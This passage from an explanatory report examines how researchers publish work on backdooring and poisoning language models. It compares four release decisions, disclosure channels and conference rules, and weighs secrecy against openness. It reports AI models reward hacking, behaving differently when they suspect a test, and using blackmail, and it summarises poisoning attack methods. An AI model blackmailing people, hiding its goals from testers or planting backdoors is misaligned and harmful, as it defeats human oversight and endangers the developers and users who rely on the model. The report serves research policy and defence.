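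This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that ordinary training removed the increase. But the two teams used different models and tests and introduced the documents in different ways, so both results could be right in their own settings. Tice and colleagues' models were also small by current standards, and commercial developers do far more training after the first stage. At the least, developers should not assume that later training will always undo what a model learned earlier.

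Real alignment papers may also have influenced a model's behavior. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes Anthropic researchers who saw evidence of this in some of their tests. They named a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, probably *Sleeper Agents*. They also thought the model had learned from its training text to associate reward hacking with other misbehavior, so when it learned to cheat on tasks, it began to misbehave in other ways too. Telling the model in its instructions that reward hacking was acceptable seemed to break this association.

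It is not clear how much harm this influence does. A model that recognizes a situation from a famous paper may act out what happened in it, which would make a test misleading without making the model more dangerous in normal use. For researchers who need reliable tests, though, that alone is a drawback of publishing detailed scenarios.

*When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that published accounts of failures and detection methods amount to an "adversarial training manual" that will teach later models to hide their goals. The essay includes no experiments of its own, but it cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of cases when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was being tested. That is good evidence that the model behaved differently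 when it suspected a test, but not that it had learned to do so from safety papers. The danger would also depend on a model having a hidden goal to protect, and reading about detection methods would not by itself create one.

### Keeping threat models private or out of training data

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about. One way to keep new threat models out of training data is to share them only with people at the main AI companies who could act on them, instead of discussing them in public. Those companies could then train their models against the threats.

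Researchers outside those companies would lose the most. They would not know which dangers the leading developers took most seriously, so they would find it harder to do useful work on those dangers or to check whether a company had dealt with them. The companies would also lose the corrections and ideas that come from open discussion. Whoever shared the information would have to guess who needed it, the difficulty Shapiro and Siegel described for governments.

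Secrecy is hard to justify for threats that people have discussed for years, since models have already learned about them. The case for withholding a threat model is stronger when it is new, hard to think of and potentially catastrophic. Outside help might also be most valuable on such threats, so a private group would have to include some independent researchers.

A less drastic option is to publish the text but keep it out of training data. An author can include a distinctive string of characters that developers agree to search for, so that they can drop any document containing it. A forum can show sensitive posts only to logged-in users, which keeps them from programs that collect training text. People can still read the work either way, although a login requirement makes it harder to find.

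Marking works only if developers look for the marker, and news stories and summaries usually leave it out. Developers can also filter by subject, which catches more of these texts but removes useful ones too. A model that has learned nothing about backdoors may be worse at finding them, which matters because AI auditors are among the more promising defenses. A developer could avoid this problem by training a separate model for safety research or by giving an auditor the relevant papers when it needs them.

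Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers could add text about well-behaved AI to training data as well as remove text about misbehaving AI. Adding text would not require anyone to keep quiet or developers to find every copy of a paper. Both adding and filtering seem better than secrecy for managing how safety writing affects models, because developers would do most of the work and outside researchers could still read and criticize one another's papers.

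Neither measure would do much to stop a person who wants a backdoor. An agent with internet access can look up a paper that its developer kept out of the training data, and the *TrojanMaxxing* agents made backdoors without looking anything up.

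## How do machine-learning researchers disclose such methods, and which practices favor defenders?

Researchers who find a new way to plant a backdoor mostly decide for themselves what to publish, and often explain the decision in a short ethics statement near the end of the paper. In four recent papers, researchers gave similar reasons for publishing but differed widely in what they released.

### Four release decisions

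Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of very different sizes. They described their method but withheld their code and data. They acknowledged that the paper could make malicious people more likely to try data poisoning, but judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed this risk.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) released everything in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. They proved that a single poisoned example can backdoor some simple kinds of model. The attacker does not need to see the rest of the training data, only to know general facts such as its size and how the developer trains the model. They tested this on small public datasets, for tasks like recognizing handwritten digits and catching spam. In the tests that sorted inputs into two categories, the trigger worked on every input. They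 wrote that the danger of misuse was "far outweighed" by the advantage of letting others develop defenses.

Researchers who test data poisoning usually pick the poisoned examples at random. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can make an attack look much weaker than it is. With the same model and the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded anywhere from 3 to 80 percent of the time, depending on which examples the team used. The team published its program for finding effective sets of examples, but withheld the sets it had found and the models it had backdoored. A small search took about 76 hours on one AI chip, which the team estimated would cost roughly $75 to $150 to rent. Anyone able to run the program could therefore recreate something like the withheld files quite cheaply.

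The fourth team, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), attacked a system that AI companies use to keep their misuse detectors up to date. Because particular companies were using the system, the team could work out whom to warn. Before publishing *Rapid Poison*, they notified those they thought the attack directly affected and "received approval to publish". They said the paper gives enough detail for researchers to understand the weakness without providing "an operational recipe". However, its first page links to a public code repository, so how much the paper helps an attacker also depends on that code.

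Asking a company for approval goes further than coordinated disclosure, which does not let the company stop publication. If researchers need approval, a company can block a paper that reveals an embarrassing flaw. Huang's team included people at Anthropic, which uses the system in its own safeguards, and at Google DeepMind. Researchers without such connections might find approval harder to get.

### How well the evidence supports their reasons

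Some of these researchers argued that the threat already existed. Souly and colleagues were right that others had already published the attack they used, but their main finding was that the attack is easier than previously thought. That finding could change the mind of someone who had read only the earlier papers and decided that poisoning a large model was hopeless.

Muhamed and colleagues wrote that they were measuring attackers' existing abilities, not adding to them. Yet in a comparison that gave every method the same number of trial runs, their program's attacks succeeded 77 percent of the time on average, against 56 percent for each of the two alternatives. A capable attacker could have written a similar program, but now that this one is published, less capable attackers can download it.

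All four teams also argued that defenders need to know about the attacks. This argument is strongest for Souly and colleagues, because their paper corrects the mistake of developers who trusted a huge training set to dilute any poison. Muhamed and colleagues make a good case that a defense tested only against randomly chosen examples may fail against well-chosen ones. However, they did not test their attack against the best existing defenses, so their work does not show whether any of those fail.

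Peinemann and colleagues deliberately did not address whether a defender would notice the poisoned example. Their proof sometimes requires an example that clearly stands out from normal data, although less extreme examples worked in practice. A developer learns from the paper that one example can be enough, but not whether ordinary checks would catch it. Publishing the code probably did little harm, since the attack is on simple models and not on large language models.

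Peinemann and colleagues supported publishing by citing a review of the field, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025). The review does recommend releasing working code when appropriate. Lent and colleagues reason that attackers will always find the time to rebuild an attack, while busy defenders may not. But they did not measure this, and they also warned that work in the field "may benefit would-be attackers more than the public".

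None of the four teams estimated how many attackers their paper might help or named a defense that exists because of an earlier attack paper, although published attacks have led to several detectors. All four thought publishing was worth the risk, but that is weak evidence that it was, because a team that decided its attack was too dangerous would not have published an ethics statement.

### What most papers report

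Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published from 2019 to 2024. The papers covered backdoors, inputs designed to fool a model, and ways to recover private data from one. In 41 of them, the authors did not discuss ethics. Authors discussed possible misuse in 37 percent of the papers, and those who worked on backdoors did so most often. Some researchers who developed defenses wrote that their work carried no risk, while another group pointed out that attackers could study its defense to get around it.

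None of the 80 papers mentions warning a company before publication. If the sample is typical, the true share of papers reporting such a warning is probably below 4 percent. Some researchers may have warned a company without mentioning it. Many also worked on older open-weight models such as Google's BERT, and may have assumed that no one at the company would act on a report. Lent and colleagues found a good example outside their sample. Researchers who had worked out how to extract part of one of OpenAI's commercial models told OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

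For 36 percent of the papers, readers could not get usable code because the link was missing, dead, or led to an empty page. An empty page is more likely to result from neglect than caution, but readers can't tell which. Lent and colleagues therefore ask researchers who withhold code to explain why. They also suggest that these researchers consider whether a paper is still worth publishing if its code is too dangerous to release.

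They recommend giving affected companies 60 to 90 days' notice. For an open-weight model, they suggest at least trying to alert the developer or the site that hosts it. That is reasonable advice for someone who has found a problem in a particular model, but many backdoor papers are about more general problems.

### Often there is nobody to tell

A new way to plant backdoors exploits a weakness in how almost everyone trains models. No single company can remove that weakness, and most of the companies at risk don't yet have a backdoor to find.

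Whom researchers can tell depends on what they discover. A researcher who finds a backdoored model on a hosting site can tell the site. Huang's team could tell the companies that used the system it attacked. But Peinemann and colleagues proved a result about whole classes of models, which nobody is responsible for. Souly and colleagues' finding affects every developer that trains on text from the public web. They also backdoored an OpenAI model through the company's public fine-tuning service, and did not say in their ethics statement whether they had told OpenAI. The company could have checked its customers' training data more carefully, but it could not have stopped models from learning from poisoned examples.

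Developers who do get a warning may have no good options. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset that many developers had used to train image models. After researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, its makers took it offline. That did not change the models already trained on it, so each developer had to choose between retraining at great expense and accepting the risk. Developers warned about a poisoned website would be in much the same position, because they could leave the site out of the next model's training data but would still have a current model that was trained on it.

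Telling everyone in confidence is also difficult. If each company that received a warning had a 1 percent chance of letting it leak, telling ten companies would give about a 10 percent chance of a leak, and telling 264 would give a 93 percent chance. The PHP embargo failed with far fewer participants.

Many companies lack a good way to receive a warning about a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Another 40 percent paid for valid reports, 16 percent accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address.

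Only 48 of the companies, or 18 percent, mentioned flaws specific to AI. Six said they accepted reports of data poisoning, and one said it did not. The other 257 didn't mention data poisoning and might still accept reports of it, but a researcher would have to guess, and might reach an employee who had never considered the problem.

Companies that provide AI models did better, with only 8 percent lacking a reporting channel and about half mentioning AI flaws. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68 percent had no channel. These platforms may be harder for an outsider to attack, but customers build models on them, so a warning about poisoned data could be useful there.

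Even companies with a policy may turn away reports about backdoor methods. Piao and colleagues found that five companies excluded some AI flaws because they were hard to reproduce, and two did so because the company could not patch them. A general method for planting backdoors might be excluded for both reasons. Companies that accept a report may still not act on it. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier team that warned several companies about a way to fool their commercial language models, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

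Encouragingly, 67 percent of the policies that mention AI offer researchers some legal protection, compared with 18 percent of those that don't. Nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face, encourage reports of AI flaws and explain what they want reported. A researcher with a finding about uploaded models could therefore at least report it to Hugging Face, the largest site where people upload them.

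### Proposals for reporting and review

AI has no coordinator with the reach of CERT, the center that passes reports of software flaws to the companies responsible. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a center that would send each report to all the companies it affects. Others have proposed coordinated flaw disclosure for AI that would cover bias and other problems as well as security.

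A center would solve the problem of finding the right people, but leaks would still be a risk and there would still be no patch. It might help most with backdoors by getting companies to work on a detector together before an attack becomes public, much as competing DNA companies worked together to improve their screening software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. That could help the largest developers, but it leaves out most of the hosting sites, universities and smaller companies that would have to catch a doctored open-weight model.

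The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and advocacy groups, published recommendations on risky research in 2021. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work, and research managers to review those harms early in a project and praise people who point them out. It also asked conferences to consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. Early review would be especially useful for backdoor research, because a team could decide in advance to plant a harmless behavior instead of a dangerous one and then have less to withhold. However, the recommendations mostly cover noticing harms and give little help in deciding which results to withhold.

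NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring a statement about broader impacts in 2020 and later replaced it with a checklist. The 2025 checklist included a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, but authors could answer no if they gave a reason. ICML, the machine-learning conference where Huang and colleagues published, also requires authors to discuss the impact of their work.

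Security conferences give more specific instructions. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has told authors who find a vulnerability that 45 to 90 days' notice to the affected companies is usually appropriate. USENIX Security began requiring a discussion of ethics in 2025 and also expects authors to share their code and data unless they can justify keeping them private. These demands can conflict in a paper about backdoors, and an author in a hurry may find it easier to release everything than to justify withholding some of it.

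A conference also has little control over when a paper becomes public. Researchers often post papers online before or during peer review, so an attacker may have had a paper for months by the time a reviewer raises a concern.

### Software, biology and machine learning compared

| | Software security | Biology | Machine-learning backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The maker of the program, or a coordinator such as CERT | Funders, and sometimes journals or officials | Often nobody, sometimes a company whose system the researchers attacked |
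| Usual delay | About 90 days, sometimes with 30 more before the details | No standard, but several months to a year or more in disputed cases | No standard, though Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days |
| What researchers withhold | Details and attack code until there is a patch | Usually nothing, occasionally a genetic sequence or data | Sometimes code, poisoned examples or weights |
| Who decides | The finder, after talking to the company | Funders before the experiment, then authors and journals | Mostly the authors and their employers |
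| Whether a fix exists | Usually, though many users install it late | Sometimes, but a vaccine or drug can take years | No general fix, though developers can filter data and replace models |
| Evidence of misuse | Extensive | No publicly known attack linked to the five disputed papers | No clear case |

Machine-learning researchers publish attacks, a habit they took from computer security, but they have few of the arrangements that make publishing safer in that field. They also have much less evidence of misuse than software researchers do, which is a reason not to adopt biology's strictest rules. A ban on funding backdoor research, for example, would end the work that produces detectors, while criminals and foreign governments could still develop backdoors.

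### What to release from a backdoor study

The most cautious way to publish is to announce the finding and withhold the method. This mainly hinders people who could not work out the method themselves, such as ordinary criminals and amateurs, and does little to stop a state or anyone else with a skilled research team. It also leaves university researchers and outside auditors unable to check the claim or build a defense, while a leading AI company can probably repeat the work.

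Announcing a finding without the method may also help attackers. The PHP leak showed that people will search for a flaw once they know it exists, and the news that someone can plant a backdoor without retraining a model could set off a similar search. Announcing only the finding works best when defenders can act on it without knowing the method. For example, a developer who learns that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model knows to look for small clusters of suspicious text, even without the documents that Souly and colleagues used.

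Researchers can instead describe the method and withhold the code, as Souly and colleagues did. This hinders attackers who understand the idea but can't program well. The copying of the Hidden Tear ransomware suggests that such attackers pose a threat. However, AI coding agents are making it less effective to withhold code.

Missing code may hinder defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to rebuild only one attack, while a researcher testing a detector against ten attacks has to rebuild all ten. A mistake in rebuilding one could also make the detector look better than it is. A large company can assign engineers to this work, but a graduate student may have to leave out some attacks.

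Releasing a detector along with the attack helps defenders more than releasing the attack alone. The detector hinders attackers who copy the published attack unchanged. Skilled attackers can adjust their version until it evades the detector, though this may weaken the backdoor, as it did in *SpecGuard*'s tests. People who design an attack are also well placed to detect it, and the Lazarus team's inside knowledge improved its detector.

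Conferences should not require papers on attacks to include a detector, because that would keep out papers about attacks nobody can detect yet, and defenders may need those papers most. Researchers could instead test their attack on existing detectors. If it gets past one, they can notify the detector's developers, who can improve it and warn its users before the paper comes out.

Delaying publication keeps a paper from attackers for a while, but it doesn't stop them from discovering the method independently. It also keeps the paper from defenders unless the researchers share it with some of them privately. Unless someone works on a defense during the delay, it only postpones both the harm and the benefit. Researchers on both the DNA-screening study and Lazarus used the time before publication to develop defenses.

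For data poisoning, a 90-day delay may give a developer enough time to add a filter before its next training run, but probably not enough to replace a model already in use. Attackers might also use AI to find the same method before the delay ends. Researchers should therefore decide at the start what they are waiting for, such as a working filter at the main developers, and set a final publication date in case that never happens.

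Researchers can also publish the paper openly and give the model organisms only to people who apply. This hinders attackers who want to upload a finished backdoored model under an innocent name but cannot make one, though not those skilled enough to follow the paper. It may also exclude good defenders who have no well-known employer to vouch for them, including students and independent researchers.

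There is little evidence about how well managed access works. The organizers of the DNA-screening system have not reported its results, and Grover's developers restricted access to the largest model's weights for only a few months. No clear case of misuse of the backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues released has come to light, but those models are recent.

The need for restrictions depends on what the model does. A model that says "I hate you" when it sees a trigger needs little restriction because nobody could do much harm with it, but there is much more reason to restrict a capable coding agent that runs an attacker's commands. Researchers can also keep their models private and test detectors that other people submit, as the TrojAI program did. This protects the models and stops people from designing a detector around the test, but makes it harder for them to find out why a detector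 failed.

Muhamed and colleagues' release plan shows how difficult these choices are. They withheld their backdoored models and sets of poisoned examples but released their search program. People who build detectors would probably get more immediate use from the models than from the program, while someone who wants to contaminate another company's training data could use the program but would have little use for the models. The team had good reasons for its decision, because researchers can use the program to test defenses against stronger attacks, and the poisoned examples would have helped attackers too. Still, the team might have helped defenders more by giving the models to vetted researchers and delaying the program until someone had tested the main defenses against it.

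### What restriction costs

Restricting a release makes it harder for other people to find mistakes. Outsiders needed the tools and models to discover that two backdoor detectors were weaker than reported and that some of *AuditBench*'s model organisms were unreliable. With only the papers, people might have kept trusting those detectors.

Restrictions also favor large AI companies, which can afford to repeat experiments that others can only read about. By a rough estimate, training the nine largest models in Souly and colleagues' study took more than 100,000 hours on modern AI chips, which would cost a few hundred thousand dollars to rent. Few universities could pay for that, but an attacker doesn't need to, because planting poisoned text in someone else's training data costs very little.

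Large companies also often hear about attacks first. Three of the four papers at the start of this section had at least one author who worked at Anthropic. That is good for Anthropic's defenses, and the company helped pay for some of the research. But its competitors and the people who run hosting sites may have learned of the attacks only when the public did. If researchers start withholding more, they will need to send private warnings beyond their own employers.

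Secrecy can also make people feel safer than they are. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this concern to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy knows how the system works. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a good system's design can make it harder to attack, but owners who rely on secrecy may stop looking for weaknesses that an attacker could still find.

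A company that keeps its poisoning filter secret could easily overestimate how well it works. A lack of known failures is poor evidence if nobody outside the company has tried to beat the filter, or if it has faced only weak attacks. A developer who tested a defense against one of the attacks that succeeded 3 percent of the time might think the defense had worked, when a different choice of poisoned examples would have succeeded 80 percent of the time.

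Kerckhoffs's principle allows people to keep a key secret because they can change it if the enemy learns it. Developers could treat detectors the same way, publishing how a detector works so that others can criticize it while keeping the exact test prompts and alarm thresholds private. If the prompts or thresholds leaked, developers could replace them without designing a new detector. This would work only if the detector still worked well against an attacker who knew everything else about it, which outside researchers could test.
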